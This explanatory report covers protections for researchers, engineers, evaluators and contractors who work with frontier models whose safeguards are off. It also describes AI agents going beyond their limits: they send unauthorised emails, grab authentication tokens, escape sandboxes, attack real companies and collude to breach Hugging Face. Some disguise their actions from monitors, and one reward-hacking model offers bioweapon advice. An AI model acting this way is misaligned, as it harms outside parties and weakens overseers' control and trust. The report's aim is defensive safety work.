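# Protecting developers and red-teamers who work with unmitigated frontier models

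## Who works with models before the safeguards are on, and what can harm them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The public usually uses them with safeguards: training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, input and output filters, monitoring, and limits on who may use which functions. Some people have to work with "unmitigated models", which run with some or all of these protections removed, reduced or not yet added. Researchers study a model while colleagues are still building its safeguards, engineers use it for everyday work before launch, outside testers ask the developer to switch the filters off, and tens of thousands of contractors chat with it so that the developer can train it further.

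Most AI safety research is about the harm that unmitigated frontier models could do to the public. The people who work with these models first can also be harmed, by what they read or by what the model does in their name, and many have little protection in their contracts. Efforts to protect them borrow from content moderation (the job of reviewing what users post on social media) and from industrial safety.

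### What is missing, and why

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts the usual protections into layers. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests. They can run classifiers, separate programs that read a model's inputs or outputs and flag or block the prohibited ones. They can also restrict access, for instance by verifying users or by confining the model to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Developers combine these layers because each has known gaps, so it matters which ones are off in a given test.

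The main reason for switching safeguards off is to measure what a model can do. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network. If a filter blocks the attempt at the second step, the tester can't tell whether the model would have succeeded. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists refusals among the things that can spoil a capability test, and asks evaluators to report how many attempts they lost that way. Safeguards can even hide a difference between two models. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests with filters and other safeguards off, but comparable with safeguards on. Anyone who tested only the protected version would have missed a gain that an attacker could use after getting past the safeguards.

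A user's experience of an unprotected model depends on which protections are missing. Developers train a helpful-only model to answer any request, including harmful ones, so its user should expect no refusals. Disabling the classifiers doesn't change the model, so it may still refuse, but no outside program intervenes when it doesn't. Anthropic offered a version of this when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that pass some queries to a weaker model, and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

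An unreleased model may have all of its protections or none. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes an internal "Model 2" that the company does not plan to release. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and has not gone through the full set of pre-launch tests, so its users know less about how it might behave, whatever filters are running. A single setting can also remove more protections than people expect. The same article reports that on Anthropic's platforms for contractors, a flag that turned off the blocking of biological-weapons content also turned off the logging of it.

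### Internal deployment

Much of this work falls under internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The report, written for Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, identifies three features of internal deployment.

One feature of internal use is lower safeguards. Developers can use a system inside the company at any stage of its safety work, including before they have added refusal training or filters, and they have less commercial reason to add safeguards quickly because customers don't see the system. Another feature is privileged access, which is permission to use the system before outsiders can. The company may give this permission to all staff, chosen teams or a few leaders, and may include contractors. Privileged access may also let an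 employee change the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. The third feature is privileged application, the use of the system for work that outsiders cannot give it. Stix and colleagues distinguish light help with personal and professional queries, support that takes over part of someone's work, and a "virtual worker" that makes its own decisions on whole projects.

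In April 2025 much of this was informed guesswork, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged, because companies disclosed so little. They could point to GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before launch. Later disclosures are consistent with their account. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new standard. (An agent is a model that takes actions through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account.) Stix and colleagues worry mainly that humans might lose control of such systems, or that a few people might gain too much power through them. They mention only briefly that internal users may face risks that external users do not.

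### Four groups of workers

Company researchers train and probe the models. In an experiment Anthropic described in August 2026, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, tasks on which a model can earn a high score by cheating, and then ran it through simulated scenarios. The model attacked simulated computer systems and was willing to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Researchers on a project like this can spend most of a day reading such output and working out what caused it.

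Engineers use internal agents for ordinary work, without trying to provoke the models. One might describe a code change in the morning, leave an agent to write and test it, and check the result after lunch. This is now the normal way of working at Anthropic, where Claude writes a large majority of the code in the company's products, as The Next Web reported.

External evaluators work for organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Irregular, a private firm. A common task in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. The evaluator builds the network, starts hundreds or thousands of runs and goes through the logs. In biology the work is more like an interview. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who took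 a helpful-only model through scenarios they had devised and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

Human-feedback contractors, who talk to a model or rate its answers, are by far the largest group. Outside vendors usually hire them. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms while the biological-weapons classifiers were off, and they produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts for harmful biological content, it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of them, and red-teaming exercises (attempts to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses) had produced all but 62 of the rest. Contact with the most dangerous biological material was therefore mostly among people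 who looked for it as part of their job. The search did not measure how much violent or sexual content the other contractors saw.

These groups work on very unequal terms. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) compared different groups of red-teamers, drawing on their own earlier studies rather than new data. The developer's employees typically have secure jobs and understand how the models work, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and non-disclosure agreements may keep them from raising concerns in public. Engineers who use agents presumably have the same benefits and technical support if they are also employees, but it is unclear how much say they have over which agent they work with.

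Evaluators' benefits depend on their own employers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and the payment never depends on the result. It lets independent laboratories apply their own methods and gives some of them extra technical information, such as a model's reasoning traces. They have real influence over how the test runs but less afterwards, because OpenAI reviews and must approve what they publish. Companies also grant access before release voluntarily, as Apollo Research (2026) pointed out, so an evaluator who falls out with a company may have no model to test.

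Contractors have the least protection, job security and support. Gillespie and colleagues describe how outsourcing leaves data workers with fewer labour protections, less secure jobs and few routes to better ones. In an early project, Anthropic told several hundred crowdworkers without special training to "make the AI behave badly" and then judge for themselves how harmful the replies were. Such workers get only the support that the organiser chooses to provide.

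### The hazards

Psychological harm is the hazard with the longest history, because content moderators have suffered it for years, and some have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Red-teaming adds to the burden moderators face, because a person testing a model for child safety may have to study how abusers operate, write to the model as one of them, and then judge whether its answer would have helped an abuser. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can cause moral injury, a lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. They also noted that little had been done to measure this among red-teamers.

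An agent can do damage through the worker's own accounts. NDTV quoted a report in which Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had, in rare instances, sent unauthorised emails to complete its tasks. In internal pilot use, the model had also aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which let a program act as a logged-in user. If the agent works through an engineer's account, the recipient of the email sees the engineer's name, and the security team may see it too when they later read the log.

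A test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models broke into a real website during an exercise at Irregular in July 2026. The fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and someone had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake.

That incident raises a legal question for whoever started the run, since breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries. Contracts are a more common legal risk. OpenAI has published excerpts from agreements that treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require assessors to get written approval before disclosing them. An evaluator who posted an alarming transcript to warn others could be in breach.

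Retaliation means that an employer or client punishes someone for reporting a danger, not necessarily by dismissing them. A contractor who complains to a vendor about a batch of violent prompts might get no further assignments, and would have trouble proving why. Gillespie and colleagues observe that labour protections are harder to assert once a company has split the work into pieces and spread it across countries.

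One hazard can also make another worse. Research on content moderators suggests that support from colleagues, friends and family is among the most effective protections against distress. A strict confidentiality agreement makes that support harder to ask for, even though the agreement may be a reasonable way to protect the model from theft.

### Ranking the protections

Occupational safety ranks protective measures in a standard order called the hierarchy of controls. Eliminating the hazard comes first, followed by substituting something less dangerous, building a barrier between the hazard and the worker, and managing the work through rules, schedules and training. Protective gear is the last resort. Measures rank higher the less they depend on people doing the right thing every time. For example, a respirator protects a worker only if it fits and the worker wears it, while removing a dangerous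 machine requires nothing further from the worker.

Each level has a counterpart in work with AI. OpenAI came close to elimination for outside assessors when it tested how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and retrain. It asked them to review its experiments instead of repeating the retraining themselves. Its reason was that few of them had the necessary infrastructure, but this also spared them the hazardous part. Anthropic used substitution in its experiment with the deliberately mistrained model. A second language model simulated the result of every action, so there was no real system to attack. Anthropic also built an engineered barrier, a classifier that detects attempts to break out of a test environment and blocks the action before it runs. Letting red-teamers opt out of topics they cannot bear is an administrative control, and counselling is the closest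 equivalent to protective gear.

The analogy is weaker at the top levels. A factory can often do without a toxic solvent, but a test of dangerous capabilities needs the dangerous capability, and a simulation may not show how a model would behave on a real network. Developers can still do plenty at the engineering level to prevent harm to outsiders. Most of the measures that Gillespie and colleagues list for psychological harm (content warnings, breaks, a choice of topics, mood monitoring, therapists) are on the two lowest levels. Automated red-teaming, in which software writes the hostile prompts, would rank higher, but they fear that it could draw money and attention away from the people who still have to do the rest by hand.

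Organisers of a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 provided therapists for participants. When nobody used them, the organisers took this as a sign of safety. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that inference, because stigma or a lack of awareness can keep people from getting help they need.

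## Deciding who gets access, and for how long

Restricting access nearly eliminates the hazard for the people it excludes, because someone who never uses an unmitigated model cannot be disturbed by it or suspected of misusing it. For the people who do get access, the access decision determines which protections they work without, for how long, and what record remains of what they did.

### From request to withdrawal

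A sound access decision starts with the applicant stating a question that they must answer and cannot answer with the ordinary model. For example, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The fully trained version refused the tasks, which left its ability unknown. A helpful-only version attempted them and fell well below the level that such a campaign would require. An applicant who only wants to see the model without its filters has a much weaker case, partly because nobody could tell when the work was finished.

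Next, someone has to check who the applicant is, whether they can do the work, and whether they might misuse the model. The more the access allows, the stricter the check should be. A contractor who only picks the better of two prepared answers can get far less out of a model than one who can ask it anything.

Measures to keep outside testers independent make their results more credible, but don't show whether an individual at the testing organisation might misuse the model. Google DeepMind described such measures in its survey response, included in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. The company said that it examines outside testers' governance and commercial ties, and that their pay never depends on their conclusions.

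The applicant should then get the least dangerous version that will do the job. That could be an older model instead of the newest one, or a model with one filter switched off instead of a helpful-only model. Google DeepMind told the institute that outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro received the model without the filters relevant to their field. Under that arrangement, a biologist has no reason to get a model that will also help with hacking. OpenAI gave at least some of its outside evaluators a helpful-only or base model (a base model has not yet had safety training). That can be the right choice when the tester needs to know what the model could do if someone removed its refusals.

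Access can also widen in stages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the review a model goes through before staff can use it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic released Model 2 first to parts of the company with better controls. He welcomed this, but noted that the review was short, consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. OpenAI appears to have moved faster. It told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of its model finished only after broad internal deployment. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before broad use begins.

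With an expiry date, access ends by default. Without one, somebody has to remember to close the account when the project ends, and forgetting has no immediate consequence. Two companies told the institute the longest time an outside evaluator had continuous access to their model before launch, and both chose "more than two weeks" (the next option was more than three). If the period is too short, an evaluator may lose access halfway through and have to publish a weaker result, so renewal should be easy for anyone who can show they still need the model.

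While access lasts, logs let a reviewer compare what a person did with what they applied to do. The reviewer can withdraw access when the work is finished, the person changes jobs, or the use no longer matches the application. Ending access need not imply misconduct, and it will be easier for everyone if the company treats it as routine.

### What the companies have said

In three rounds since July 2025, the Future of Life Institute has asked companies which safeguards they require when staff across the company use a frontier model. One possible answer is that the company restricts helpful-only models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. Another is that it logs all inputs and outputs and keeps the logs for at least 30 days.

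Three companies gave the Future of Life Institute widely different answers in July 2025. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, selected both safeguards, along with filters, analysis of all internal use and live monitoring. xAI selected only the 30-day logs. OpenAI selected nothing and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities and requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach or are likely to reach the "Critical" level. OpenAI said it had no model at that level.

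OpenAI gave the same answer in November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute also surveyed Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the other four companies selected time-limited access to helpful-only models, and one of them also selected the 30-day logs. A third declined to choose from the list, writing that its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use.

The 2026 index contains less information on this point. Five of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded returned the survey, and only two of them answered this question. OpenAI described its monitoring of internal coding agents. The other answer, apparently from Z.ai, includes everything Z.ai had selected in July 2025 except time-limited access to helpful-only models. xAI did not return the survey.

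No company reported the practice in 2026, though two had a few months earlier. This doesn't show that both had abandoned it, because most companies left the question blank, and an unticked box may only mean that someone filled in the form differently. There is also no sign that the practice is spreading. The evidence for it is companies' own descriptions of their rules, which reveal little about how often staff apply for access, how many applications companies refuse, or whether access ends on schedule.

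The survey also leaves out human-feedback contractors, the largest group of workers. Its question about helpful-only models covers only staff, and its questions about outside access cover only organisations that test a model before launch.

### One setting, two protections

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic had no biological classifiers blocking those contractors' requests. Roughly 50,000 people got this access without anyone deciding they needed it, because traffic from the feedback platforms carried a flag that the company had intended only for internal use.

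A blocking classifier can stop a prohibited exchange and also record it for later review. Some staff have to turn off the blocking to test a model, but they have much less reason to turn off the recording. Anthropic's flag turned off both. The Next Web quotes the company's statement that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

Without the record, it was much harder to notice that the blocking was gone. A reviewer would have seen no alerts from the contractor platforms, just as if every contractor had behaved perfectly. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, but no one would think to search them unless they already suspected a problem.

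*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the incident, argues that logging should keep running whatever happens to blocking. It also proposes regular tests in which engineers send a known violation through the system and check that it triggers an alert. One such message on a contractor platform in May 2025 could have exposed the gap that day. The proposal's weakness is that someone has to choose where to send the test messages. Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Engineers who made the same omission might not have tested the affected platforms.

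With the classifiers off, a malicious applicant mainly had to get past a hiring process in which outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. According to the Risk Report, many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the threat from people trying to produce known rather than novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks that, for known weapons, AI makes the most difference to people with few resources of their own, so these are not the hardest applicants to stop.

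Before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and a red-teaming job would have been enough, according to The Next Web's description of a footnote in the report. Such a job would also have provided cover, because red-teamers have a legitimate reason to ask a model about weapons.

It is hard to blame the vendors alone for this. A firm that recruits people to chat with a model and rate its answers has little reason to screen them as strictly as people who will handle pathogens. Ordinary hiring checks may be adequate until somebody turns off the classifiers. Only Anthropic was in a position to know both how strict the vendors' checks were and which protections were active.

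### What the search can and cannot show

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message that humans sent on the platforms during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the remaining 440 transcripts, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises and 62 did not.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

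The evidence for the 62 is good because people read each transcript. The figures also suggest that hardly any of the 50,000 contractors needed the classifiers off. Anthropic could have kept the normal protections on for most contractors with little effect on their work, and strictly vetted only the much smaller number with red-teaming assignments. That would have been cheaper and less intrusive than investigating the backgrounds of 50,000 people.

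The red-teaming transcripts are a weaker point. If the random sample came from the 378, staff read about 8% of them. If ten of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. A malicious red-teamer would also have been hardest to find in this group, because their questions would have looked like their assignments. To find such a person, a reviewer would need to compare each transcript with the task the worker had been given at the time.

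Sonnet 5 could also have missed people who asked only questions that looked innocent on their own, or who spread their questions over many conversations. Anthropic could estimate how much it missed by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many it flagged. Dividing 1,197 by 133 million doesn't give a rate of misuse, because the larger number counts exchanges, several of which can belong to one transcript, and because most of the flagged transcripts came from people doing their jobs.

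Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk of real-world harm, in part because most of the conversations were short. Mowshowitz, writing about biological risk in general, is less reassured by brief contact with a model, because someone trying to build a weapon may be stuck at one point, and a single exchange might be enough to get them past it. The short conversations are still some evidence for Anthropic's view, since a person who needed help with many steps would probably have left longer ones, but they are weaker evidence about someone who needed only one answer.

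All of these figures come from Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a different part of the document for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it had missed other problems of the same kind, and it raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz thinks undiscovered problems are the right thing to worry about, given how long the mistake lasted and how many people it affected.

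### Contractors with a key they should not have had

A separate incident on the same platforms involved deliberate misuse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic investigated a tip it received from outside the company in April 2026. It found that a small number of contractors at its data-labelling vendors had used a security flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a company's models. The contractors had used the key on models unrelated to their assigned work.

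One of these was Claude Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), reach customer data, or break into the company's core networks.

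Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors were probably not working on biological weapons. He would worry more about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model on them.

Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report from the same month that a group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had guessed the model's location with the help of leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. It had not used the model for cyberattacks, but reportedly still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The date and the contractor's involvement fit the API-key incident, but do not establish that the two were the same event.

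Limits on the key would have been more dependable than better background checks, which might not have stopped the contractors who took it. People can pass an honest vetting process and misuse their access later, out of curiosity or because a friend asks. If the key had worked only for the models that the contractors' tasks required, stealing it would have gained them little, and if it had expired after a few days, their access would have ended even with nobody watching. The ninety-minute response was fast, but it began with a tip from outside, after the route had been open for weeks.

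If an incident involves a key or account that several contractors share, an investigator may be unable to tell who used it, and all of them come under suspicion. Individual accounts with narrow permissions therefore protect contractors who had nothing to do with the incident, as well as the company.

### Logs as protection and as surveillance

A good log can help an honest worker a great deal. When Anthropic reviewed the flagged transcripts, staff read only a sample of those from red-teaming exercises, but they read all 62 that came from neither those exercises nor Anthropic's own teams. A red-teamer whose assignment was on record already had an explanation for their alarming questions. Without that record, they might have had to explain months later why they had asked a chatbot about pathogens. A written application for access helps in the same way, provided the worker can get a copy.

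In another incident in Anthropic's report, an employee's unmonitored agents deleted a large number of other jobs, and the company could not establish why because there were no logs. An employee in that position cannot prove that they never asked for the deletion.

How long a company keeps its logs matters too. The 30 days in the Future of Life Institute's survey would be long enough to answer most questions about last week's work, but the contractor gap lasted eleven months. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it could have searched only the last month or so when it discovered the problem, and neither the company nor its contractors would have had evidence about the earlier months.

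The same search also shows how monitoring can intrude on privacy. A model went through everything that about 50,000 people had typed over eleven months, although most of them had given no cause for suspicion. People who spend their working day in open-ended conversation with a model may well mention their health or family, or say that a task has upset them. Anthropic's plans for internal work go further. The company wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it centralises logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to look for concerning behaviour by both human and AI insiders.

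Logging has a legitimate security purpose, as the incidents above show. But workers can't easily tell whether a manager will later use the same logs to measure their speed or find out who has been complaining. If they suspect this, they may stop writing candid notes or move difficult conversations to personal phones, where no reviewer will see them. Workers are more likely to trust a log if they know beforehand what it contains, who can read it and why, and if the company keeps it out of performance reviews.

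Outside evaluators have a different objection. Their test questions lose some of their value if the developer keeps them, because it could train its next model on them, even by accident. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it neither logs nor retains outside evaluators' interactions before launch, to protect their intellectual property, although evaluators share prompts and answers where both sides have agreed to it. OpenAI offers to retain nothing if an evaluator asks and it is technically possible. Both arrangements protect the test, but they leave the evaluator's own copy as the main record of what happened. An evaluator that accepts one of them should keep complete logs, in case someone later accuses one of its staff of going beyond the agreed work.

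A company can avoid some of the conflict by handling the content of a conversation separately from the facts about the session. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests that an independent service should issue a receipt for each request before it goes through, recording the task's identity and the configuration in force. A company could keep these receipts for years without storing any of the conversation. They could have revealed that the contractor platforms were running without biological classifiers, without anyone having to read a conversation. They would be less help to a red-teamer accused of asking for something outside the assignment, who would need the transcript.

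## Sealing the test environment and proving that it is sealed

Once an evaluator has permission to run a model with its filters off, the sandbox may be the only thing keeping it away from other people's computers. If the sandbox has a gap, an agent in a hacking test may break into a real company instead of its simulated target, and whoever started the run will have to explain it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed break-ins of this kind from environments their staff had believed were sealed.

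Factories have a similar problem with machines that start up while someone is repairing them. They solve it with lockout–tagout, a procedure for isolating a machine, locking it off and testing the isolation before anyone works on it.

### The factory procedure

The US rule is *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1989. It covers repair and maintenance work in which a machine could injure someone by starting unexpectedly or releasing stored energy, and it sets out six steps in a fixed order.

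Suppose a worker has to replace the blade of an industrial mixer. They first find out what kinds of energy the mixer uses, how dangerous each one is and how to control it. They shut the mixer down in the usual orderly way, then isolate it from every energy source, perhaps by opening a circuit breaker and closing a steam valve. Pressing the "off" button isn't enough, because push buttons and similar controls don't count as isolating devices under the rule. The worker puts one lock on the breaker and another on the valve. Each lock identifies the person who put it there, and normally only that person may take it off. The worker then releases any energy left in the machine, such as steam pressure in a pipe, and verifies that the isolation has worked before reaching in. According to the training provider OSHAcademy, verification includes trying to start the machine, and some companies call their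 whole programme "Lock, Tag, Try".

A tag is a warning sign with words such as "Do Not Start". Employers may use tags without locks only if the equipment can't be locked, or if they can show that their tags protect people as well as locks would. Workers who use tags must learn that a tag doesn't physically hold anything in place and "may evoke a false sense of security".

OSHA also requires a host employer and an outside contractor to tell each other about their lockout procedures. Each member of a crew adds a personal lock and removes it only on finishing, so the machine stays off until everyone has left it. At least once a year, an employee who does not use the procedure must inspect it.

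### The equivalent steps for an AI test

In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices that it also follows internally. Neither Anthropic nor OSHA compares these practices with lockout–tagout, so the parallels below are only an analogy.

| Factory step | Closest practice on Anthropic's list |
|---|---|
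| Prepare | Confirm that the task has a solution, and decide which targets and actions are in scope |
| Shut down | None, because the model has to run |
| Isolate | Allow no internet access by default, and no outside connection except to the model itself |
| Lock and tag | Keep API keys outside a hardened sandbox (lock), and state the scope in every prompt as an instruction (tag) |
| Release stored energy | Nothing specific |
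| Verify | Check the configuration before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under supervision |

A model can't be switched off during its own test, so the work resembles a special case in the factory rule, in which a worker has to turn the machine back on briefly to test or adjust it. The worker clears away tools and people, takes off the locks, runs the machine, and isolates it again before continuing. Evaluators could likewise treat internet access as a temporary exception for the few tests that need it. Anthropic plans to work with those evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. A connection opened on purpose can still be unsafe. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

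Keeping API keys outside the sandbox is like keeping the key to a padlock in one's pocket, because an agent can search every file it has and still not find a key to use elsewhere. The closest thing to stored energy is whatever earlier runs left behind, such as passwords, files and changes to a shared system. Anthropic's list doesn't mention these leftovers, although they mattered a good deal at OpenAI.

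Verification is the most demanding item. The evaluator first has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then tells it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally a second sandbox around the first. Because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs, Anthropic wants its partners to test the sandbox this way at length before they begin the evaluation.

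### Irregular: a connection that nobody knew was open

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular built. The prompts presented the environment to the models as a simulation with no internet access, and staff at both companies believed this. But the machines had a live internet connection, which Anthropic attributed to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

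Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It attacked that company in four separate runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

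The connection therefore went unnoticed for about six months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first hadn't detected anything either. Anthropic started looking on 23 July and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. It accepts that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped to expose the problem sooner. OSHA's requirement that host and contractor exchange procedures suits this case, because each company could assume that the other had dealt with the hazard. Anthropic also reviewed its own recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a break-in to an outside system.

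The models could not be relied on to notice when they had reached a real system. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. It has since concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action one at a time, they judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

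The internal research model did stop when it recognised the name of a real company, which Anthropic at first found encouraging. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. An evaluator can't count on an agent to notice that the sandbox is open and stop on its own.

### OpenAI: isolation that the agents defeated

OpenAI's staff had better grounds for their confidence, because they had "tested and validated" the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July 2026 they were testing models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. They had designed the sandbox to keep agents off the internet and separate from one another, but the agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software. The agents then broke into Hugging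 Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task but took part anyway. The agents seem to have taken part mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They thought the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version didn't check for this, so the break-in couldn't have improved their results.

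OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the software service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began blocking the known routes to the internet. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents found another route the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and connected it to the break-in on 20 July.

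The factory rule covers hazards that can return. If stored energy could build up again, workers must keep verifying the isolation until the job is finished. OpenAI had rebuilt the software service, but that couldn't remove anything the research model might have learned from training during the weeks when agents had a message board and unintended internet access. Later in July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material left by earlier runs.

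Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, and OpenAI set the period they could examine. They had about 1,300 long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts had disguised some of their actions. The examples they saw were small tests, but they couldn't rule out having missed better disguises. A log can serve as proof that a sandbox contained an agent only if the agent can't alter the log.

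### Mythos Preview: a model told to escape

Anthropic had already tried something like the last lockout step on Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (Tech Newsday, 2026), which draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that staff put the model in a restricted sandbox and told it to try to get out. It succeeded, reached the internet and emailed the researcher in charge. Futurism adds that the model posted about its escape on several hard-to-find public websites without being asked. The model did not show that it could reach Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights.

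Unlike the staff at Irregular, this researcher knew the model would try to escape. Finding a gap is a useful result for such a test. The problems were that the sandbox opened onto the real internet and that the researcher apparently learned of the escape from the model rather than by monitoring it.

Anthropic's August practices address both problems with close supervision, no internet connection and preferably a second sandbox. The second sandbox serves the same purpose as clearing people away from a machine before starting it. It is also more dependable than the instruction to stop and report, because Mythos Preview went beyond its instructions after it escaped.

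### Impossible tasks and written limits

Agents at both companies tended to go out of bounds when they were stuck. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. These were 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. At Irregular, the research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable.

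Confirming beforehand that a task has a solution would help with the first of these problems. It might not reveal that a target will disappear partway through a run, and the runs in the Irregular incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Evaluators may also want to include some unsolved tasks, since otherwise they can't tell how far a new model has advanced. Agents need a safe way to give up on those tasks.

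In one of Anthropic's replays, the instructions included a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The research model abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Opus 4.6 tried to use a similar command during the January incident, but a configuration error kept it from working, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Evaluators should test the exit command along with the sandbox before they start.

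The prompts at Irregular also contained a false statement and set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic now recommends the instruction "You should not access the internet" over the claim "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox leaks, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false, and a model that accepts it has a reason to treat every real system it finds as part of the simulation.

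Even a well-worded instruction only warns a model and does not block it. Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. In a similar replay, a note from the operator forbidding access stopped Opus 4.7 completely. In a run as long as Mythos 5's, which had nearly 1,900 actions, the opening prompt is far back by the time it matters.

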